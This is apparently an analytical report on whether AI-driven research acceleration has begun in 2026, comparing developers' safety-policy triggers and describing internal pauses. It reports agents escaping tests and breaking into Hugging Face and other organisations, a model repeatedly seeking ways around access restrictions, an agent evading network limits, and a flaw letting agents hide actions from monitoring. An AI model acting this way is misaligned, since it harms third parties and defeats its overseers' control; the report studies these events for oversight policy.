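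OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether real tasks that its researchers gave to AI agents from January to July 2026 had succeeded, and how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. These tasks are closer to research than benchmarks are. However, OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes, and researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the mix may change as the agents improve. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. That counts slightly against a takeoff having begun by July, as does OpenAI's separate finding of only a small increase in its own pace.

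### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A doubling of the pace matters much more if it leads to another doubling. Once AI does all the research, whether that happens depends on the returns to research effort, r. If r is 1.4, a 10% larger research workforce eventually makes software about 14% better. When AI systems are the whole workforce, that amounts to a workforce about 14% larger, which then improves software by about 20%. If r is 0.7, the same 10% increase leads to improvements of 7%, then 5%, and the process fades. When r is exactly 1, each improvement is the same size as the last, so 1 is the dividing line between growing and shrinking improvements.

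Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of their three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1. The intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21.

Chan and colleagues derived their tenfold acceleration after full automation from these estimates. In their model, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ − β), where λ measures how much extra researchers add, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and r is the ratio λ/β. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first would take about 4.5 months at the recent pace. If r held and no other bottleneck emerged, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today after nine doublings, or about 17 months.

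Both conditions could fail. Researchers estimated r from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so they may have overestimated it by crediting software with gains that came from chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which would make them too low. Economists have also tested these models mainly on industries growing by a few percent a year, which is a weak basis for predicting tenfold acceleration.

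Computing power may be the most important bottleneck, because researchers need it to test ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far extra researchers can substitute for computing power. Chan and colleagues conclude from it that software alone could not cause a takeoff if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones in some cases. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simple way to learn more, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

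The time each round of improvement takes also limits acceleration. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that progress cannot head toward infinity at a fixed date unless that time rapidly approaches zero, which is difficult if a training run takes three months. Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without heading toward infinity, so this limit does not rule out a takeoff.

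Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough today, with people still doing much of the work. They call the condition "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI can keep speeding up progress in capabilities without any growth in human labour or computing power. Chan and colleagues consider it necessary for a takeoff driven by software. Three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

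- the return to research, or the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- the response of capabilities to efficiency, about 6.5 on a scale built from Epoch's index
- the response of research effort to capabilities, which is the least certain of the three

The third factor must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which means research productivity must rise by about 15% for each extra point on the index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the actual gain since coding agents appeared has been about 9% per point. That makes the product about 0.6, which is too low for the acceleration to sustain itself, though they think it has been increasing.

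This is some evidence that a takeoff had not begun by the summer of 2026, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and nothing else changes, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7%, and the condition is already met. If research effort has recently grown faster than threefold, the required gain rises. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that it may have. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

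The two calculations are compatible, because r can be high enough (above 1) for full automation to start a takeoff while the partial automation of 2026 is still too limited to start one. A high r should make people more worried about the next stage of automation, but it is only weak evidence that a takeoff has begun, since a high r is almost equally likely if one hasn't.

### What AI researchers expected

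Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), out of 182 they invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

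The interviewees agreed much less about a takeoff. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included doubts that growth would be explosive. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. An AI system that regularly produced important new training methods would therefore be a much stronger sign of acceleration than one that wrote more code.

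Participants also disagreed about red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Some objected that a line precise enough to enforce, such as a benchmark score, may no longer track the danger. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that a line would be set so early that it blocked useful work or too late to be useful. A former frontier-company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all participants favoured measures to increase transparency.

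The interviews are more useful for deciding what to look for than for judging whether a takeoff has begun. Participants spoke before most of the 2026 measurements existed, and ten were recruited through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Company researchers see more evidence, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies. One person coded the interviews and AI classified answers for the charts, so the exact counts may be somewhat unreliable.

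### Grading the signs

In the table, a weak sign changes the odds that a takeoff has already begun by less than a factor of two, a moderate one by a factor of two to five, and a strong one by more than five. The grades are judgements.

| Sign | Latest evidence | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% at Anthropic, May 2026 | Weak, for | Good coding tools would produce it without a takeoff |
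| Staff estimates of productivity | Up to twelvefold among some Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Weak, for | Informal, and much larger than the gain in overall progress |
| AI-led share of research | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | Moderate, for | Close to the mechanism, but the company's own models rated the work |
| Pace of progress at one developer | 1.9 times the earlier pace, October 2026 | Moderate, for | Computing power does not explain it, but it may be a one-off gain on easily checked tasks |
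| Epoch's capabilities index | About 14 points a year, September 2026 | Weak, against | No second acceleration, but it misses unreleased models |
| METR's time horizons | At least 16 hours for Mythos Preview | Weak, for | The best models have reached the top of the scale |
| OpenAI's real research tasks | Help needed in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks, January–July 2026 | Weak, against | Realistic tasks, but researchers chose them and an AI classifier judged them |
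| Returns to research effort, r | Central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 | Weak, for | Mostly concerns what would follow full automation |
| Strength of today's feedback | About 9% per index point, with 15% needed | Weak, against | One different input can reverse the result |
| Researchers' opinions | 25 interviews, August–September 2025 | Weak, neither way | Older than most of the measurements, and not a random sample |
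| Pace per unit of compute that keeps rising at several developers | Nobody has reported this | Strong, for, if it appeared | A new technique or a single company's methods would be unlikely to explain it |

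## The triggers written into developers' safety policies

Some developers have promised in their safety policies to take certain steps once AI can do enough of their research. They write, interpret and revise these policies themselves. The wording also matters outside the companies, because such policies are a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

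The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The description of Google's approval procedure comes from *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

| Developer | Level of automated AI research | Who decides | What must follow |
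|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost; or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review, if the public risk report omits important evidence; delay only in some competitive situations |
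| OpenAI | High: AI helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Critical: AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
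| Google DeepMind | AI progress reaches about twice its 2020–2024 pace; or AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Bodies such as the AGI Safety Council | Those bodies review and approve a response plan |

### How high the thresholds are

Anthropic's doubling is harder to reach than it sounds, because progress compounds and doubling the pace means squaring a year's growth. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, as much as it normally grows in three years.

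OpenAI's Critical level is higher still, because making the same progress in a fifth of the time means moving at five times the 2024 pace. A developer moving at three times that pace could cross Anthropic's line and still be well short of OpenAI's. The fivefold pace must also last several months before OpenAI's trigger applies, and after three months a company would already have made 15 months' progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI could act sooner if it judged that it had a superhuman research scientist, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company doesn't say how to tell such a system from current models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

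OpenAI may change these levels. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. On 18 November, OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include a trigger that automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Software can check for this within seconds, unlike a doubling in the pace of research, which no software can reliably detect.

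### Proving danger or ruling it out

A company can promise to act once it has shown that a model is dangerous, or to act unless it can rule the danger out. Suppose it counts a danger as shown when the probability reaches 95%, and as ruled out when the probability is below 5%. If the evidence puts the probability at 40%, the company may carry on under the first promise but must act under the second.

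The two promises require different amounts of evidence. From a starting probability of 20%, showing that a model is dangerous takes evidence 76 times as probable if it is dangerous as if it is safe. Ruling out the danger takes evidence only about five times as probable if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Under the threshold rule, F/(F + B), where F is the harm of an unnecessary action and B is the benefit of a necessary one, a developer that requires 95% before acting behaves as if F were 19 times B. That might be reasonable for abandoning a research programme, but hardly for restricting a model's internet access for a week.

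OpenAI used the lower standard for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, from a few days of preliminary tests and the opinions of experts. It tightened security, extended its monitoring and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the stricter controls. It could lift all these measures if further tests were reassuring.

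Two weeks earlier, people had argued about the same level, Critical, as if it required proof. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High, not Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported the view that, to reach Critical, a model might have to demonstrate a more severe exploit, such as one giving deep control of an operating system.

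The standard of evidence could determine whether Anthropic has crossed the AI research threshold in its own safety policy. The confidence interval around METR's 1.9-fold estimate includes 2, so a doubling of the pace has been neither shown nor ruled out.

Anthropic's wording combines the two standards. The word "determine" suggests that the company needs proof that the threshold has been met, but it only has to expect a doubling, and automation need only be a plausible cause. From October 2024, its earlier policy instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. By 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out its AI research threshold with confidence, and said that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it also published a report on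 the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the requirement to show that a model was far enough from the threshold.

A trigger that applies whenever a developer "cannot rule out" danger may stay on permanently, because developers will be able to rule out less as models improve and tests become less informative. This does little harm if the response is closer monitoring, but a developer that had promised to halt might never restart.

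### Safety cases

Another approach requires the developer to argue that going ahead is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. An AI developer could have to make one before continuing to train a model, not just before releasing one.

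In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and was holding back its largest planned run until smaller ones had provided some of that evidence. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would concern whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

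Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are similar. Once AI reaches the automated research threshold, a developer should argue convincingly that:

- users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a powerful state
- malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, will not gain significant help in causing one
- the models are unlikely to cause one on their own

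Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and thinks third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI has argued that international standards could provide shared definitions of high-quality evidence. Until someone writes those definitions, the terms "sufficient" safeguards and "strong" argument do not correspond to any particular probability of disaster.

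The safety case would also be hardest to trust when it was most needed. Anthropic warns that by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. If a safety case is written largely by the models it covers, people or tools that those models cannot influence would need to check it.

### Anthropic's changed pledge to pause

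Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if others do not.

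Its main reason was that the danger depends on what several developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was giving up the appearance of "binding ourselves to the mast". But he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

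Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which require it to have a model that has crossed the automated research threshold or soon will. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, though a pledge to pause is arguably most useful under competition, when a company is most tempted to continue. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time.

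Anthropic's reasoning is more convincing for a long halt than for a month's pause, because a month would use up only a small part of a year's lead. Yet Anthropic's rewritten policy removed the unconditional promise for both. OpenAI had already made its limits depend on what rivals did. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another developer had released a similar one.

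### How the triggers go wrong

Measures can become less useful over time, as METR's time horizons have. OpenAI's latest proposal relies partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A trigger based on perplexity alone could therefore have missed the acceleration that reasoning models brought in 2024. Outsiders also cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published.

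Companies also assess their own risks. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the board and an independent trust have to approve it only if comparisons with rivals' risks play a major role. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders make the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only risk category without outside evaluators in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5. Self-assessment makes it easier for a company to underestimate risks, a concern that experts shared in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. Anthropic has some protection against this, because at least 200 employees receive the full risk reports, staff can report violations anonymously and the trust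 can request an outside review.

A company can also change its threshold as it gets closer to reaching it. In February 2026, Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April it specified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The July version also measures the doubling against the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, over at least three generations of models.

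Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize". This is a fair reason, since a steady pace is not a takeoff, but the change of baseline could matter a great deal. If Anthropic's models shared in the 90% speed-up that Epoch found in April 2024, METR's 1.9-fold acceleration would put them at about 3.6 times the pace before that date, well past the February threshold and just short of the July one. Part of that increase would have come from reasoning models rather than automated research, so even the February wording might not have settled the matter.

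Finally, crossing the line may lead to little more than a report. The firmest consequence in Anthropic's policy is an outside review, which applies only if the company has redacted so much of its public risk report that readers cannot assess its conclusions. Reviewers then receive an almost complete version and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic also plans ambitious security projects, detailed logs of its AI development and more thorough tests of its models, but it describes its roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. For a model used only inside the company, it allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that the risks are significantly higher than before. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, those 30 days would bring as much progress as ten months do now.

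OpenAI's promised response to a model that reaches its Critical level is severe but vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the company for not yet specifying the safeguards for such a model. Leaders who would have to halt development until they had invented adequate safeguards have a strong reason to conclude that the model has reached only the High level.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues suggested a more modest response in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). Once AI significantly automates or accelerates development, companies should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and detect AI agents that misuse computing power. They should also tell their governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks and protect their software from theft. None of this requires a halt, so a company could reasonably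 start as soon as it can no longer rule out that AI is accelerating its research.

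## Slowing research inside a company and starting it again

A developer that suspects its research is accelerating can choose to delay, limit or pause part of its AI research or training without shutting anything down permanently. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this repeatedly in 2026. Their experience gives some evidence of what a developer gives up during such an internal slowdown and how the slowdown ends.

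### Six ways to slow down

The option that slows research least is to keep a new model out of capability research for a fixed time. Researchers keep using the previous model, so the company loses only the extra progress the new one would have brought. If the new model would speed up research by 10%, a 14-day delay loses about a day and a half of progress, and managers can end it the same afternoon they decide to. Under the threshold rule, F/(F + B), a measure with so small a loss needs very little evidence. With an F of 0.1 and a B of 5, it is worth taking once a takeoff is 2% likely. A company could reasonably make the delay a standing rule.

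A developer can also limit the computing power or the autonomy of its research agents. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was spending over $600 a day on computing for AI agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile were spending more than $7,000. A cap of $1,000 a day would probably not affect about half the researchers, but it would cut the heaviest users' agent budgets by 85% or more. Requiring a person to approve each experiment would take staff time instead. Managers can lift either limit overnight. Both limits act directly on the feedback loop, so moderate evidence, such as a steep rise in the share of research that AI leads, would be enough to justify them.

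A pause on some training environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) takes longer to undo, because engineers have to check each one and often rebuild it. In July OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then reviewed the affected work item by item. Some of it resumed fairly quickly, but on 18 August a significant number of projects were still on hold. The evidence for pausing only some environments should be specific, such as a security flaw in one of them, because a general suspicion of takeoff gives no reason to close one environment and leave another open.

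Pausing whole training runs delays the finished model and leaves expensive chips idle unless the company has other uses for them. Engineers can usually resume from a saved copy, within days if nothing needs repair, but sometimes they choose not to. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that after an incident in September, OpenAI ruled out resuming training of the model involved and planned a fresh run. Being unable to monitor or contain the model would be reason enough to pause. The pace of progress alone might also be enough, since on the earlier illustrative numbers a brief pause is worthwhile once a takeoff is about 5% likely.

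Delaying the next large training run can set back every later model by the same amount. Managers can end the delay whenever they like, but they cannot recover the lost weeks. Before delaying the run, they should therefore have evidence that the next model's safeguards will not be ready in time, or that progress has been accelerating for too long to be explained by a one-time gain.

Withholding a finished model is often the most expensive choice, because the company has already paid for the training and gives up the sales. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "costly delays" that followed when the company held models back. A company can reverse the decision in a day. But withholding a model does little to slow a takeoff, because staff can still use it for research and may even gain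 computing power that would have served customers. Withholding makes most sense when a model could do harm in customers' hands.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In July, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI traced the attack to a research model it had never intended to release. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations.

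OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Anthropic reported in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI had already paused one model before the attack. The model could work alone for very long periods and kept looking for ways around the restrictions on what it could access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August and restarted it on the 28th.

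Three weeks later OpenAI stopped again, pausing work with its most capable models after an agent in training got around network restrictions on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. The company said it resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI gave this account on 23 October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported, so for three weeks people who relied on its earlier announcement could have believed training was still on hold.

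On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. He also announced a 14-day wait before the company uses any new advanced model to help build its successors. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* says Anthropic will impose the wait, while Infocom reports that the company plans to try it out. Neither describes a rule already in force, so the wait was still a plan at the start of December. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen it, and he recommends that a future law set a wait of 60 to 90 days.

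| Slowdown | When and how long | Stated reason | Restart | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff use of a model built for long tasks | Before 20 July; length not given | The model got around restrictions | Limited access, after tests based on past failures | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the July attack; two weeks | The attack, early signs of dangerous cyber skills in Astra, and rapid internal progress | By 18 August, under stricter controls | OpenAI |
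| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | More evidence of safe behaviour needed | After new safety and security requirements; some smaller runs stayed on hold | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | July to August; several weeks | Followed the break-ins at three organisations | Date not given | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October; 11 days | An agent in training reached the internet | After repairs, with internet access barred | The Tribune, The Straits Times |
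| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Researchers' safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour | None reported by 30 November | KTVU |
| Anthropic: full internal use of one frontier model, and general release of new ones | Autumn; length not given | Safeguards must keep up with development | No date given | Business Standard, Scripps News |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January; at least six weeks | "To hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" | January, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Business Standard |
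| Anthropic: use of new models to build their successors | Planned; 14 days for each model | To stop a model from starting on the next one at once | When the 14 days end | Business Standard |

### Whether acceleration prompted any of them

Most of these slowdowns followed a security or alignment incident. In August OpenAI mentioned rapid progress in its internal research, but only as a reason that better safeguards were more urgent. It restricted Astra after tests of the model's capabilities, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. But a model can be dangerously good at hacking without speeding up AI research, so those restrictions were not a response to acceleration either.

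Anthropic's November delay is harder to classify. Amodei denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. But earlier that month, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. The Indian Express also reported that in September Amodei had given AI's growing role in building its successors as one of two reasons his position had hardened. The timing of METR's estimate and Amodei's September explanation suggest that acceleration was part of the motive.

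But the delay's stated purposes were to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic had said only that it might soon cross its own acceleration threshold. Delaying pretraining also slows AI-led research only indirectly, because staff can keep using the current models for it. The delay was probably a response to the general speed of progress, with acceleration as one reason among several. Anthropic did not tie the start of the delay to any published measurement, and it has not named one that would end it.

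The 14-day wait is meant to limit acceleration. If four months normally pass between a model's first use in research and its successor's, the wait would lengthen that cycle by only about 12%. If AI cut the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it. However fast research became, a company could not produce more than 26 generations a year. That would rule out the runaway growth Ord examined, which requires the time for each round to approach zero. A company could evade the limit, though, if it were able to call each new model an update of the last.

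Common Dreams (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, as objecting that nothing Amodei proposes "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today." Even a 90-day wait would allow four generations a year, and each could be a much bigger advance than the last. A waiting period would therefore protect against the most extreme kind of takeoff but do little to slow a moderate one.

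### Whether a slowdown is early, cheap and reversible

A brief pause had the lowest threshold in the earlier worked example because it was assumed to do little harm if unnecessary. It also has to come early to do much good, and most of the 2026 slowdowns came late. Mediafax reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June, and that the company did not find out until 11 August. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring system detected the problem after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could dismiss the alert within 30 minutes.

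The automatic stop that OpenAI announced in November should shorten such delays when a model reaches the internet. It would not help with a takeoff, which might set off no alarm because unexpectedly fast research looks like good news.

OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Brockman said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In November he and Altman wrote that OpenAI had made its September pause "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. None of these statements gives a figure for the loss from pausing, and a company asking for shared rules has a reason to stress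 how much it loses by being cautious.

WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. One day's trading can't show that investors liked the delay, but it is some evidence against the idea that they would be certain to revolt.

Employees could oppose a slowdown or support it. Researchers whose experiments stop for weeks may be tempted to join a rival that has not paused, but OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once a few candidates had told them this was why. If he is right, easier recruitment would make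 up for part of what a company loses by slowing down, and rivals may copy the slowdown.

Losing ground to rivals is more serious. According to Amodei, American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only 12% to 23% of the lead over China. The small gaps also make the delay less worrying, because a company that falls six weeks behind is still close to the front and can catch up if a rival has a setback or pauses too. But they also mean that one company's pause protects the public only a little, since another developer may reach the same capability within months.

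Catching up after a pause would be much harder during a takeoff. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a company that paused for six weeks would miss more than a year of progress at today's pace, and its rivals would be using their better models to widen the gap. A pause is therefore easiest to reverse before anyone can be sure it is needed, which is a good reason to set a low threshold of evidence for pausing.

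A company can also announce a pause that changes little. In mid-August, while OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold, its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the held run restarted, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model came from the company's largest training run to date. The held run was for later versions of Astra, so the release did not depend on it. OpenAI did delay other parts of Astra's development and might have released it sooner without the pauses. But when a company stops one kind of work, its staff and chips may move to another. The pace of progress over the following months is better evidence of a slowdown than the announcement.

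Safety work can continue during a pause, and may even speed up. Infocom reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others will follow. Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But safety researchers also need to run frontier models, so a broad pause can stop their experiments too. OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment projects to its new, more secure systems first.

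A short pause can also provide information. In the September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. Those findings concerned security, and nobody has reported learning from a pause whether a takeoff has begun. Anthropic could use its 14-day waits to investigate this by comparing the pace of research just before and just after staff gain access to each new model, which would directly measure how much each model speeds up the work. Two weeks is too short for a clear answer about one model, but several such comparisons would be better evidence than staff surveys.

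Altman and Amodei both reject a complete stop. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that pacing does not mean stopping, and Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". In September Amodei argued that American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese developers are free to continue. Yet he thinks an extra year or two for alignment research, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the danger. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, and OpenAI's two pauses of known length add up to 25 days. Companies that act alone seem willing to spend weeks, which is enough to repair known flaws but far less time than Amodei thinks would be valuable.

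### A checklist for restarting

A pause over a security flaw can end when engineers have fixed the flaw. A pause over acceleration has no such natural end, so the company should decide what would end it before it begins. Managers could write down answers to these questions:

- What does the company need to learn, and what result would allow a restart? Before restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, to see whether the new safeguards would catch it. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. Anthropic's condition for January, that it must be satisfied with its progress, gives outsiders nothing comparable to check. For a pause over acceleration, the test might be whether people can still follow and correct what the research agents do.
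- Who judges the result? OpenAI and Anthropic have made these decisions themselves. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, and by then training had been running again for three weeks. Embedded evaluators could check such repairs before a restart.
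- By what date will someone decide? A date for a decision is better than a date for an automatic restart, which managers could simply wait for. The benefit of a pause may also shrink as engineers run out of serious flaws to fix. If a second fortnight costs as much as the first but would bring only half the benefit, the 4.8% threshold from the earlier example rises to 9.1%.
- What restarts first? Safety research and small experiments can show whether the new safeguards work before the company risks them on its largest run.
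- What would stop the work again? The company should name the observation and the person on duty who can act on it without waiting for a meeting.
- When will the company tell the government and the public? OpenAI's account of its October restart came 22 days after the event, twice as long as the pause had lasted.

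## Emergency powers governments already have and the proof they require

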